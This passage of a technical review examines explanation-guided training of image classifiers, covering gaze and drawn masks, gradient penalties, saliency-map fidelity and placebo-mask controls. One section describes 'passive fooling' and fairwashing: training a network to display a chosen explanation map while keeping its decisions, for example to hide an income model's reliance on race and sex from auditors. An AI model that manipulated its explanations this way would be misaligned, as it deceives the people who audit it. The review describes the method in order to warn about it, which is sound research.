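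Consistent mistakes are probably more harmful than random ones, because a model can learn them as if they were part of the task. Two studies of related kinds of annotation suggest that such mistakes are common. *Decoupled Single-Mask Annotation Noise Detection via Cross-Sectional Patch Self-Consistency* (2026) found that errors in outlines of blood vessels varied systematically with the vessel's direction, size and brightness. Giving less weight to poor outlines improved one measure of overlap by 1.4%. *Automated interictal epileptic spike detection from simple and noisy annotations* (2025) concluded that the original annotators' errors often resembled true spikes, which are a sign of epilepsy in magnetic recordings of the brain. In its experiments, performance dropped sharply once random label corruption passed 10%. The models in both studies learned to reproduce the outlines or labels,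 so these figures may not apply to explanation penalties.

### Is the expert's skill a ceiling?

Coglianese and Crum suggest that an expert's ability could limit how well a guided model performs. Once a model outperforms people, training it on where they look may help little. In 2024 they thought such cases were still rare, but detecting synthetic faces may already be one.

The face results suggest that annotators' ability doesn't strictly limit the model's. CYBORG reached an AUC of about 0.7 on a type of task where people had done no better than chance. Annotators mark where to look, but the model still learns what to look for from the labels, so it can find patterns in the marked area that the annotators missed. However, a central blob worked even better than the human maps, so the annotators may have contributed little more than a preference for the middle of the face.

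Experts' own accuracy limits a model more strictly when they also supply the labels. *GazeRIB* (Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) trained models to grade lung disease on a four-point scale. Pairs of readers agree on 60–80% of such grades, and the test treated the median reader's grade as correct. A model more accurate than the median reader would lose marks wherever the two differed.

### Whose gaze to use

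*GazeRIB* mainly tests how much the choice of expert matters. Five radiologists and three residents, who were still in training, viewed the same 80 X-rays up to nine times each while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Kittisut and colleagues darkened the parts that a reader had not looked at and trained networks on the darkened images. They then trained a new final classifier on ordinary X-rays and tested the models on 2,897 others. The table gives changes from the unguided baseline in percentage points, averaged over seven architectures and ten seeds. Macro F1 is the F1 score averaged over the four grades.

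| Whose gaze | Darkened training images | Macro F1, home hospital system | AUC, first outside dataset | AUC, second outside dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader (average) | 680–720 | +1.87 | +0.03 | −1.40 |
| Three residents | 2,120 | +5.85 | +1.93 | −0.45 |
| Five radiologists | 3,565 | +5.39 | +1.96 | −0.95 |
| All eight | 5,685 | +7.47 | +4.24 | +0.75 |

The gain from a single reader's gaze wasn't statistically significant on the original dataset, and on the second outside dataset the average single-reader model was significantly worse than the baseline. One likely reason is that a single reader's map leaves out too much. It kept about 21% of the image, and the area shared by two readers' maps was only 41% of the area they covered together. Picking the best reader isn't a safe alternative, because the radiologist whose gaze helped most on the original dataset ranked last of the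 eight on both outside datasets.

The gains over the baseline are hard to interpret because training updated the whole network in the guided models but only the final classifier in the unguided ones. Comparisons between groups of readers avoid that problem, but larger groups also supplied more training images. The number of images can't explain every difference between groups, since the five radiologists provided 68% more than the three residents without producing a larger gain on test images from the same source as the training images.

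The residents' gaze was about as useful as the radiologists'. This suggests that developers may not need the most senior experts, but residents are far from novices. *VISER* pooled gaze from experts and non-experts, and Boyd and colleagues used untrained people for both faces and irises, so neither shows how much expertise adds.

### Gaze or drawn regions

*VISER* compared gaze with drawn regions as guidance for training models to detect fake irises. The researchers left out one of seven types of fake at a time, trained 12 models on the rest and tested them on the missing type. Without guidance, an average of 78% of fakes got through when the system rejected 1% of genuine irises. Four versions of gaze guidance lowered that share by 8 to 11 percentage points, while drawn regions raised it by 1 to 3 points. The best gaze version was significantly better on four types of fake and significantly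 worse on none, but it still let about two-thirds of the fakes through.

The drawn regions came from the same Notre Dame volunteers whose annotations had improved CYBORG's AUC on irises, so the same marks can help on one test and fail on a harder one. The *VISER* researchers point out that the volunteers had to highlight five regions and may have included unimportant ones to reach five. Blurring the drawings until they were as diffuse as the gaze maps didn't make them useful, so the amount of area covered doesn't fully explain the difference. But different people produced the two kinds of map, which could also have affected the result.

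An expert's gaze isn't always informative. *FixationFormer* (2026) tested a model that takes a radiologist's gaze path as input alongside the X-ray. On one of three datasets, adding gaze didn't raise accuracy and a model given only the gaze failed, which suggests that those recordings contained little diagnostic information.

A radiologist's gaze covers everything they examine, but the model may need to learn about a single finding. *From Complete Scanpaths to Finding-Level Gaze Targets in Chest Radiography* (2026) therefore extracts a separate gaze map for each finding. Earlier work had used the gaze from the 1.5 seconds before the radiologist mentioned a finding aloud. The new study checks its maps against ellipses that radiologists drew around the abnormalities, so researchers can detect a poor map before they train a classifier on it.

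### What cheaper annotations give up

Outlining an object in an everyday photograph takes one to two minutes, while drawing a box takes about ten seconds, according to *The Missing Point in Vision Transformers for Universal Image Segmentation* (2025). The outline's extra precision may be wasted. A model's saliency map may have only about 3% of the input's resolution, according to *SAGE* (Crum and Czajka, 2025), and CYBORG shrinks human maps to match the model's map, which would erase most of the outline's detail.

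Training a model on boxes drawn around abnormalities in X-rays may be enough to improve its performance at other hospitals. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared a model trained on such boxes with one trained only on disease labels. Two radiologists checked each X-ray, and a senior colleague settled disagreements about the boxes. The label-only model detected fractures with an AUC of 0.93 on data like its training data, but only 0.51 and 0.55 on two outside datasets, where the box-trained model scored 0.67 and 0.78. The box-trained model also had a different architecture and used larger images, so the boxes may not account for all of the improvement.

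Another way to save money is to have a program produce the masks. Boyd and colleagues replaced the human maps with automatic outlines of the whole face, iris or chest, and tuned both kinds of guidance in the same way. The outlines gave between a sixth and a half of the human maps' gain, depending on the task and architecture. For faces, outlining only the features that people had tended to mark, such as the eyes, nose and mouth, gave roughly 80% of the gain. A developer could therefore collect a few human annotations, see what people mark and automate the rest, provided that a program can find the important features as easily as it finds facial features.

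Programs can also learn to predict gaze. Ma and colleagues tested this on mammograms, where real gaze from one radiologist raised AUC from 0.888 to 0.940, while predicted gaze raised it to between 0.900 and 0.925, depending on how much of the image the mask removed. On photographs of scenes, accuracy was slightly lower with predicted maps than with no mask. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) also found that all five training methods it tested were less accurate with masks from SAM, a general-purpose segmentation tool, than with masks from a program trained for the task.

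Whether human marks are worth paying for also depends on how much more data would cost. Judging by Boyd and colleagues' tuned results, marking an iris image is worthwhile only if it costs less than collecting and labelling about 1.5 more images.

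## Why correcting a model's explanation may not correct its decisions

Even a complete and accurate expert mask may fail to fix a model, because an explanation penalty acts on the model's saliency map and only indirectly on its decisions. The penalty rewards plausibility, which is the map's agreement with what a human expert marked. This improves decisions only if the map keeps its fidelity (called faithfulness in many papers) during training, meaning that it still matches what drives the model's output.

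### A penalty that acts only at the training points

The RRR loss penalises the gradient, or slope, for the marked pixels, but only at the training images. An invented function shows how little that may constrain a model. Suppose a shortcut s takes only whole-number values in the training data, and the model's output is

f(s) = s − sin(2πs)/(2π)

The function is a smooth staircase, flat at each training point and steep in between. Its slope is 1 − cos(2πs), which is 0 at every whole number, so the penalty is zero on every training example. But f(0) = 0, f(1) = 1 and f(2) = 2, so the output still reproduces the shortcut exactly on those examples.

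Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, found a milder version of this in a trained network. They fitted a small network to labelled points in two dimensions and wanted it to ignore the vertical coordinate. They first trained it with the gradient penalty but without weight decay, the term in the RRR loss that discourages large parameters. The boundary between the classes was almost vertical at every training point, as it should be, but bent between those points, so moving a new point up or down could change its class. The bends disappeared when they added strong weight decay.

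Their first theorem explains why smoothing was needed. It applies to Gaussian processes, a way of fitting functions that is easier to analyse than a neural network. Each input feature has a length scale θ, and a longer length scale gives a smoother function. Let r be the expected value of 1/θ², so a small r means strong smoothing. The true feature is x₁, the shortcut is x₂, and training forces the slope in the x₂ direction to be zero at every training point. If the shortcut then moves by δ, the theorem gives

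f(x₁, x₂ + δ) − f(x₁, x₂) ≥ 2δr · Θ(x₁²x₂⁶ + δx₁²x₂⁵)

where Θ means "grows in proportion to". In words, the output still changes with the shortcut, by an amount proportional to r, however many zero slopes training enforces. The model becomes insensitive to the shortcut everywhere only if r is very small. But r applies to both features, so the same smoothing limits how sharply the model can respond to the true one. In this simple case a developer could smooth the shortcut's direction alone, but a neural network has no separate smoothness setting for each input feature.

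The theorem is better read as a scaling rule than as a strict minimum. The constants hidden in Θ depend on the training data, and if every training value were zero, the fitted function would be zero everywhere and wouldn't change. Heo and colleagues extend the argument to two-layer neural networks, where the possible change grows with the squared size of the weights. Weight decay, usually treated as a routine setting, keeps the weights small and so may account for much of RRR's effect.

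### Changing the irrelevant region during training

Heo and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't need a saliency map. If a region is irrelevant, the model should give the right answer whatever that region contains, so they alter the region during training:

L = Σ_n [ℓ(f(x_n), y_n) + α · max ℓ(f(x_n + ε·m_n), y_n)]

Here ℓ is the prediction error, y_n is the label of image x_n, and the mask m_n is 1 for irrelevant pixels and 0 for the rest. The maximum is over every change ε that alters no pixel by more than a set limit, and α is the weight on the second term.

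Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so the researchers tried three approximations. Avg-Ex adds random noise and averages the error. PGD-Ex searches for the most harmful change in seven steps. IBP-Ex passes a whole range of pixel values through the network, which gives guaranteed limits on the output, and trains on the worst case within those limits. In large networks, the limits become too loose to be useful. On skin images, PGD-Ex took 4.9 times as long as standard training, and IBP-Ex took 2.2 times as long.

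A second theorem states the advantage:

|f(x₁, x₂ + δ) − f(x₁, x₂)| ≤ 2 · C · r · δ_max · f_max

C is the largest distance, along the shortcut's direction, from any possible input to the nearest input on which the trained model has a low error. δ_max is the largest distance in that direction from any input to a training point, and f_max is the largest output. If training covers every possible input, C is 0 and the shortcut cannot change the output, even without smoothing. C is hard to measure for real images, so the theorem explains why the method could work but doesn't certify a particular model.

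The methods were tested on three image collections with known shortcuts. The digit images were a harder version of the usual test with planted squares: half of each image was a decoy whose colour gave away the label, and the decoy and the digit swapped places at random. The leaf photographs were taken in a laboratory, and standard models had learned to use the nutrient solution behind the leaf. In the skin images, half of the harmless lesions had a coloured patch beside them, but none of the cancers did. The table shows accuracy on the worst-performing group of images, averaged over three random seeds.

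| Training | Digits with decoys | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| RRR | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| PGD-Ex | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| IBP-Ex | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| PGD-Ex with RRR | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| IBP-Ex with RRR | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

Combining the two approaches made a very large difference on the digits, and the gradients may explain why. The typical gradient in the decoy half was much smaller for the best RRR model (0.0023) than for the best IBP-Ex model (6.7), but as a fraction of the gradient on the digit it was larger (0.26 against 0.05). RRR had made the model less sensitive to everything, including the digit, while IBP-Ex had kept the digit's influence without fully removing the decoy's. A developer who checked only the size of the penalty would have preferred the RRR model, which relied more on the decoy relative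 to the digit.

The leaf test favours any method that discourages use of the background, because the researchers replaced the background of the test images with a uniform colour. The skin results give little evidence that the models became better at recognising cancer. Only harmless lesions had patches, so an unguided model can treat the absence of a patch as a sign of cancer, which helps it catch cancers but also causes false alarms. The unguided model correctly classified 79.6% of cancers and 55.9% of harmless lesions without a patch, an average of 67.8%. With RRR the figures were 63.2% and 67.1%, an average of 65.2%. With PGD-Ex and RRR together they were 70.4% and 69.6%, an average of 70.0%. Much of the improvement in the worst group therefore came from classifying more lesions as harmless, which reduced false alarms but missed more cancers. The averages also differ by less than the variation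 between runs for some groups.

Some of these models also continued to use the patch, which their training was meant to make irrelevant. When Heo and colleagues painted over the patches with their average colour, accuracy on those harmless lesions fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for PGD-Ex and from 98.5% to 81.6% for IBP-Ex, though results varied a lot between runs. Training had covered only changes up to a limit, and removing a patch may well exceed that limit.

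### When there are many irrelevant features

Random changes also work less well as the number of irrelevant features grows. In another result, Heo and colleagues consider a linear model with D irrelevant features that each equal the label y exactly, and one true feature that equals y plus noise of variance 1/K. During training, Avg-Ex adds independent noise of variance 1 to each irrelevant feature. The true feature's weight is then

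w = K/(K + D)

and each irrelevant feature has a weight of 1/(K + D). With K = 10, the true feature's weight is 0.5 when there are 10 irrelevant features and only 0.01 when there are 990. One noisy copy of the label is a poor guide, but the noise in 990 copies largely cancels when the model averages them. Images have thousands of pixels, so this could matter in practice, although few real shortcuts repeat the label separately in every pixel.

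RRR has the same problem in this example, because in a linear model with squared error, penalising the squared weights of the irrelevant features with a strength of 1 has the same effect as adding noise of variance 1. A developer could compensate by making the noise or the penalty stronger as D grows. With noise of variance 99, the true feature's weight at D = 990 would be back at 0.5.

### Correcting one map and leaving another

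Different explanation methods can give different maps for the same model, so correcting one map may leave the others unchanged. Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, measured this on the digits with planted squares, where RRR raises test accuracy from 78.9% to 98.8%. The researchers then examined the guided models with four explanation methods:

- The input gradient, which RRR itself penalises.
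- Integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.
- Grad-CAM, a class activation map that uses gradients to weight the network's patterns.
- LIME, which hides parts of the image many times and fits a simple model to the changes in the output.

Their wrong-reason score is the share of the square's pixels that a map highlights. To compute it, they keep only the map's positive values, scale them from 0 to 1 and count the pixels above a threshold. The last column of the table shows results for RRR combined with a penalty on Grad-CAM maps and a third penalty, RBR, which is based on how training examples influence predictions.

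| Explanation method | Unguided | RRR | Grad-CAM penalty | All three penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 23.1% | 0.0% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 41.3% | 0.0% | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 38.7% | 13.3% | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| LIME | 59.8% | 32.1% | 33.3% | 27.9% |

RRR completely removed the squares from the explanation map it penalised and from a closely related map, but LIME, another explanation method, still highlighted almost a third of the squares' pixels. Either the model still used the squares, or LIME wrongly indicated that it did.

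The accuracy suggests that the problem was mostly with LIME. The test images had squares of random shades, so a model that relied on them should have made mistakes, but the RRR model was as accurate as one trained on digits without squares. The scoring may also exaggerate small effects, because each map's highest value becomes 1. A square that barely affects the output can count as highlighted if nothing else in the map has much effect either. Several successful methods that work in quite different ways all had LIME scores between 32% and 38%, which could be roughly what LIME gives on these images even for a sound model.

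On the other hand, accuracy reflects only changes to the final answer, and a square could still make the model less confident without changing which digit it chooses. LIME's score for a model trained without squares would help settle the question, but the published scores don't include one. If that score were also about 30%, the error would clearly be in LIME.

The results for HINT, which only rewards use of the right regions, are another reason not to judge models by these scores. HINT reached 96.6% accuracy, but its Grad-CAM score was 46.8%, worse than the unguided model's. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that a low score under the explanation method used in training isn't enough to show that a model has stopped using a shortcut.

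*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) extends the comparison to six explanation methods. Guidance through input gradients carried over most reliably to other gradient-based maps, and less reliably to LIME and other methods that alter the input or fit a simple substitute model. The training losses that most improved the models' behavior did not always produce the most plausible maps.

### How reliable saliency maps are

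Older evidence that many maps have poor fidelity helps explain why they disagree. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, reviews several of these findings. Adebayo and colleagues showed that some saliency methods can be insensitive to a model's parameters or to the labels it learned from, so their maps may reveal little about the model. Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels that maps ranked most important and retrained the models, and several methods did little better than a random ranking. Later work found that the value used to fill the removed pixels can distort such tests. Other researchers changed maps by altering images in ways that people couldn't see.

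When a tiny alteration to an image changes the explanation map, either the explanation method or the network may be at fault. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that existing tests largely fail to account for whether the network's output also changed. If it did, the new map may accurately reflect a fragile network. This matters for guidance because replacing the explanation method won't fix a network whose decisions are unstable.

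There is no agreed test of an explanation's fidelity to the model. One common measure, comprehensiveness, is how far the model's score falls when the features marked as important are removed. Sufficiency is how far it falls when only those features remain, and infidelity measures how well the explanation predicts changes in the output. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that such measures can rank two explanations differently, so choosing a measure isn't a neutral decision.

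Comparing the map with an expert mask doesn't avoid the problem. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) explains that a map can fall on the target even though the model uses the surroundings, and that a high-fidelity map can miss the target because the model does use them. If a classifier recognises boats by the water, an accurate map should highlight the water. An explanation penalty would count that map as an error, and training could then change the map without changing the classifier's reliance on the water.

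### Showing one map and deciding by another

A network can learn to produce a chosen map while making almost the same decisions as before. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, called this "passive fooling" when the resulting map is uninformative. They took three networks already trained on everyday photographs and trained them further with the loss

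L = L_C + λ · mean of (h − m)²

Training combines the ordinary classification loss, L_C, with a term that pushes the network's saliency map, h, to match a map chosen in advance, m, and λ sets how much the match counts. If m marks only the border, the network learns to produce maps that highlight the border, whatever the image contains. Accuracy fell by only about two percentage points, or one point if any of the model's five best guesses counts as correct. The false maps appeared across the whole validation set, not just on the training images.

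This loss has the same form as CYBORG's, with an arbitrary map in place of the human one. A developer could also use it to hide which features a model relies on. Heo, Joo and Moon trained an income classifier whose explanation gave high importance to race and sex. After further training, the explanation no longer showed those two features, but accuracy barely changed. Fooling one explanation method often fooled others too, so an auditor can't rely on agreement between maps. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, a 2020 paper on similar manipulations, concludes that common explanation methods should not serve as proof that an algorithm decides fairly or sensibly.

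A class activation map can closely match an expert's map even when the model's decision depends on the wrong feature. Suppose, as an invented example, that an X-ray classifier's map has three cells, for the lung, a side marker and the background. The cells contribute 10, 1 and 0 to the score for "pneumonia", and 10, −1 and 0 to the score for "healthy". The totals are 11 and 9, so the model answers "pneumonia". The lung adds the same amount to both totals, so the whole difference comes from the marker. But scaled from 0 to 1, the pneumonia map is (1, 0.1, 0), which almost matches an expert's map of (1, 0, 0). A penalty for differing from the expert's map would be close to zero.

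In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) showed that training with a deliberately useless map need not reduce accuracy. They trained networks to tell real irises from six types of fake or abnormal ones, using either human maps or a map that marked only the edges of the image. Over five runs, mean accuracy was 0.9723 with the human maps and 0.9766 with the edge map. Grad-CAM highlighted the edges in the models trained with the edge map, but these models evidently still had enough information to classify the irises. The test images contained the same types as the training images, so this result doesn't show whether human maps would help with a new kind of fake.

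These demonstrations used target maps that the researchers knew to be wrong. They show that a model can match a map without using the marked region, but not how often this happens when an expert provides the map and nobody intends to deceive. It seems most likely when the shortcut is easy to learn and the real signs are difficult, since training then puts little pressure on the model to replace the shortcut.

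### Comparing the maps for both answers

One response is to examine the difference between the maps for the two possible answers. In the X-ray example, subtracting the "healthy" map from the "pneumonia" map gives (0, 2, 0), which reveals the marker. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *Divisive Decisions*, define this difference map as

d = norm(t − f)

where t is the map for the correct class, f is the map for the incorrect class, and "norm" scales the result from 0 to 1. They subtract before scaling because the original values add up to the scores that decide the answer.

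They tried it on models trained with edge maps for X-rays, irises and synthetic faces. In the examples they show, the difference map highlighted the chest or a medical device in the X-rays and the area around the eyes in the faces, while the ordinary map highlighted the edges or nearby areas such as the chin and hair. But they trained only one model for each task and judged the maps by eye. The new maps look more plausible, but this isn't enough to establish that they accurately reflect how the models make decisions.

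A larger test on everyday photographs measured how much the maps changed after one round of passive fooling. On ResNet-50, the mean squared change was 0.232 for Grad-CAM and 0.057 for the version that subtracts the average score of the other classes. That version also changed much less than Grad-CAM on two other architectures, but on the fourth, ConvNeXt, it changed slightly more (0.115 against 0.111).

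Piland and colleagues also trained models to make the difference map match the human map. The baseline was ordinary human-guided training, which matches only the map for the correct class to the human map. Each figure in the table is the mean AUC over the training runs, followed by the standard deviation.

| Task | Ordinary guidance | Difference map |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic faces | 0.602 ± 0.029 | 0.651 ± 0.041 |
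| Fake irises | 0.786 ± 0.091 | 0.770 ± 0.097 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.866 ± 0.005 | 0.857 ± 0.005 |

The gain on faces came entirely from images made by four generators in the StyleGAN family, one of which had supplied fakes for training. On images from the two less closely related generators, AUC fell from 0.576 to 0.555 and from 0.376 to 0.348. So the difference map seems to have helped the models recognise variations on a familiar kind of fake, but not less familiar ones. Two further loss functions that constrained both maps brought no gain on X-rays either. One of them raised the AUC on irises, but only by 0.004.

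### Making the explanation stable as well

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, keep the gradient penalty but apply it around each training image as well as at the image itself. They call the method R⁴, for "robustly right for the right reasons", and its loss for one image is

L = ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · max ‖m · ∇f(x + m·ξ)‖

The maximum is over every change ξ to the masked region that is no larger than ε. Training searches for the nearby version of the image where the model is most sensitive to the irrelevant pixels, and penalises the sensitivity there. This would reveal the steep parts of the earlier staircase function, whose slope is 0 at each training point but reaches 2 halfway between them.

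If the gradient in the masked region never exceeds δ* for any change to that region of up to ε, such a change can alter the output by at most δ*ε. Ghitu and colleagues state a looser limit, δ*ε(1 + ε/2). Their proof assumes that a small gradient also means small curvature, which isn't true in general, but the simpler limit doesn't need that assumption. Keeping the gradient small across this whole range therefore limits the region's effect on the decision itself. Producing a misleading map isn't enough to meet this condition, but the model could still use the shortcut when the change is larger than ε.

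The maximum is again too hard to compute exactly. Rand-R⁴ samples random changes and Adv-R⁴ searches for a bad one, so both may miss the worst case. Cert-R⁴ uses interval limits like those in IBP-Ex, so the true worst case can't exceed its estimate. The table shows worst-group accuracy for Cert-R⁴ and earlier methods. The digits in this test have small squares in the corners, so the results aren't comparable with those for the half-image decoys.

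| Training | Digits with squares | Skin images with squares | Skin lesions with patches | Plant leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 22.4% | 48.4% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| RRR | 85.4% | 68.3% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| IBP-Ex with RRR | 88.1% | 70.1% | 70.9% | 76.0% |
| Cert-R⁴ | 94.7% | 78.1% | 71.5% | 82.3% |

The paper's headline figure is 20% fewer errors than the best earlier methods. The advantage is clearest on planted squares. On the skin lesions with real patches, Cert-R⁴ is only 0.6 points ahead of the best earlier method in the table, and the standard deviation between runs is 9.2. Rand-R⁴ did better there, at 78.2%, but on the leaves it reached only 66.5% and varied by 29 points. A user wouldn't know in advance which version to choose, so taking the best of the three results for each dataset would overstate the benefit. The comparison also omits PGD-Ex with RRR, one of the two best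 methods in the earlier study.

Cert-R⁴'s accuracy dropped rapidly when the researchers changed the network's size, and interval limits are usually too loose for large networks. For a larger network, ResNet-18, they used the other two versions. Of the errors in the masks, making them too large did the most harm because it discouraged the use of relevant pixels. Masks that were too small had little effect. Experts who mark irrelevant regions for this method should therefore keep their marks tight.

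In an appendix on weight decay, Ghitu and colleagues report that the accuracy of the earlier methods on the digits hardly changed when they varied the share of training images that had masks, but fell quickly when they moved weight decay away from its best setting. This fits the first theorem, which predicts that a gradient penalty needs strong smoothing. Some of the improvement credited to expert masks may therefore come from the smoothing, so a fair unguided baseline needs its own search for the best weight decay.

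## Checking that the experts' knowledge causes the improvement

A guided model can outperform a well-matched unguided one even if it has learned nothing from the experts' marks. An explanation penalty, like weight decay, makes the model fit the training labels less closely. This effect, called regularisation, can improve results on new data regardless of what the experts marked.

### The control procedure

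To find out whether the content of the masks matters, a developer can train five matched versions of a model:

- an unguided model
- a model with an extra penalty that uses no masks
- a guided model with random masks
- a guided model with reversed masks, which swap the relevant and irrelevant parts
- a guided model with the expert masks

Each version needs an equally thorough search for good settings. Random and reversed masks serve as placebos because they give the model the same kind of penalty without the experts' knowledge. To justify their cost, the expert masks have to outperform the placebos, the mask-free penalty and the unguided model.

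### Random cues that worked as well as human ones

The best-known test of this kind concerns visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a photograph. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) examined two methods that had raised accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points on the VQA-CPv2 dataset. The shortcut in this dataset is to answer from the wording of the question alone. "No" is a more common answer than "yes" in the training set, but the test set reverses this, so a model that has learned to answer "no" without using the picture will do badly on the test.

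Both methods start from a model that divides the photograph into regions, and use gradients to measure how strongly each region affects an answer. HINT penalises the model when its ranking of the regions differs from a human ranking. SCR penalises it when an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one does, or when the most influential region supports wrong answers more strongly than the correct one. HINT's human rankings came from maps of where people looked, which covered 9% of the questions. SCR's cues came from people's written explanations.

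Shrestha and colleagues trained both methods with human cues, with reversed cues and with random importance scores. They kept the random scores fixed in one version and redrew them on every pass through the data in another. The table shows mean accuracy over five runs. The unguided model scored 40.1% on the test set and 84.0% on the training set.

| Cues | HINT, test | SCR, test | HINT, training | SCR, training |
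|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% | 73.9% | 75.9% |
| Reversed | 48.0% | 49.2% | 71.2% | 75.7% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1% | 49.2% | 71.9% | 69.6% |

Accuracy with human and placebo cues differed by at most 0.2 points on the test set, and none of the differences were statistically significant (all p-values were 0.3 or higher). Every version differed significantly from the unguided model. These tests compared accuracy on 5,000 subsets of the questions after averaging the five runs, so they don't account for variation between runs. Non-significant results also don't prove that the versions are equal, but any benefit from the human content must have been very small compared with the 8-point gain. HINT with human cues and its placebo versions were either both right or both wrong on about 90% to 92% of questions, compared with 84% for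 HINT with human cues and the unguided model.

The fall in training accuracy suggests that the penalties weakened the model's learned assumptions about which answers are likely. Shrestha and colleagues argue that this produced the gain, and only because those assumptions were wrong for the test set. On VQAv2, an ordinary version of the dataset in which the assumptions remain useful, HINT with human cues lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

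The breakdown by type of question supports their argument. HINT raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 41.1% to 65.2% with human cues and to 66.9% with fixed random cues. Accuracy on counting questions, which depend heavily on finding the right objects, stayed below 14% with every method. For SCR, however, the effect of the cues depended on the type of question, which the overall scores don't show. On questions that needed neither a number nor a yes or no, it scored 48.0% with human cues and 45.1% with random ones, while random cues did better on yes-or-no questions. The human cues may therefore have preserved some ability that the random ones damaged.

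Guidance had a small effect on which regions the model used. With human cues, the rank correlation between HINT's sensitivities and the human maps rose from 0.01 to 0.10. But for 70% of HINT's correct answers, and 80% of SCR's, the most influential region was not among the three that people had found most relevant. The placebo versions did worse on this measure but were just as accurate overall, so the model's greater use of relevant regions doesn't explain its higher accuracy.

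### A penalty without any cues

To test the regularisation explanation directly, Shrestha and colleagues replaced the cues with a penalty that pushes the score of every answer towards zero, including the correct one:

L = BCE(P, A) + λ · BCE(P, 0)

P is the list of the model's scores for all possible answers, A is the list of correct scores, and 0 is a list of zeros. BCE is binary cross-entropy, a measure of error for scores between 0 and 1, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Applying this penalty to a fixed 1% of the training questions gave an accuracy of 48.9%, which is between the accuracies of HINT and SCR with human cues. Applying it to all the training questions gave 48.2%.

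It is less clear how the penalty helps. For an answer whose correct score is a, the loss is lowest when the model's score is a/(1 + λ). If the penalty applied to every question and training reached this optimum, every score would shrink by the same factor and the model's top answer wouldn't change. The gain must therefore depend on training that stops short of the optimum, or on limits to what the network can fit. The result still shows that a developer could obtain the improvement without paying for annotations.

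### Reversed maps for irises, faces and X-rays

Crum and Czajka ran a similar test on image classifiers, using their own method, SAGE, and three others. SAGE makes three blurred copies of each training image: one in which only the marked region stays sharp, one in which only the marked region is blurred, and one blurred all over. The loss trains the network to give similar outputs for the original and the first copy, and similar outputs for the other two copies, in which the marked region is blurred. SAGE doesn't use saliency maps, which Crum and Czajka consider too unreliable.

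A further term acts on the embedding, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer:

max{d(z, z₊) − d(z, z₋) + μ, 0}

Here z is the embedding of the original, z₊ that of the copy with a sharp marked region, and z₋ that of the copy with only that region blurred. The distance d is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two embeddings. The margin μ is the distance between the embeddings of the original and the fully blurred copy. The term is zero when the original is closer to z₊ than to z₋ by at least μ. A matching term does the reverse for the fully blurred copy, favoring an embedding closer to z₋ than to z₊.

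Crum and Czajka compared SAGE with six other guided methods, using the same network (ResNet-50) and training settings. The table shows mean AUC over five runs.

| Training | Fake irises | Fake faces | Abnormal chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.878 | 0.487 | 0.832 |
| SAGE | 0.945 | 0.587 | 0.850 |
| MENTOR | 0.909 | 0.506 | 0.844 |
| CYBORG | 0.886 | 0.531 | 0.840 |
| UNET+Gaze | 0.861 | 0.409 | 0.835 |
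| Gaze-GNN | 0.842 | 0.524 | 0.796 |
| Human-guided blurring | 0.834 | 0.464 | 0.803 |
| GG-CAM | 0.615 | 0.452 | 0.784 |

Four of the seven guided methods did worse than the unguided model on irises, and three did worse on each of the other tasks. Using the same settings for every method makes the comparison simple but may suit some methods better than others. The ranking also depends on the network. With EfficientNet, CYBORG scored 0.800 on irises, while the unguided model scored 0.883. With DenseNet, CYBORG beat SAGE on faces and X-rays. The face results are close to chance, and the paper gives two different face scores for some methods, including 0.487 and 0.474 for the unguided model.

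The researchers then reversed the expert maps and trained four of the methods again. If guidance works by directing the model to the right features, this should remove the benefit. The following calculation gives the share of the gain that remains:

share kept = (AUC with reversed maps − unguided AUC) / (AUC with expert maps − unguided AUC)

When the maps marked the wrong regions, SAGE on irises kept about 42% of its gain and lost the other 58%. The share kept is (0.906 − 0.878) / (0.945 − 0.878) = 0.028/0.067.

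| Method and task | Expert maps | Reversed maps | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE, irises | 0.945 | 0.906 | 42% |
| SAGE, X-rays | 0.850 | 0.836 | 22% |
| MENTOR, irises | 0.909 | 0.893 | 48% |
| MENTOR, X-rays | 0.844 | 0.842 | 83% |
| CYBORG, irises | 0.886 | 0.888 | 125% |
| CYBORG, X-rays | 0.840 | 0.836 | 50% |
| UNET+Gaze, irises | 0.861 | 0.882 | no gain to keep |
| UNET+Gaze, X-rays | 0.835 | 0.842 | 333% |

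UNET+Gaze did better with reversed maps on both tasks and on faces. Crum and Czajka suggest this is because it learns to draw the gaze map in a separate part of the network, which has no direct connection to the classifier. On faces, SAGE's AUC fell only from 0.587 to 0.577, so it kept about 90% of its gain. By the same calculation, HINT kept 98% of its gain on VQA-CPv2 with reversed cues.

### How much five runs can settle

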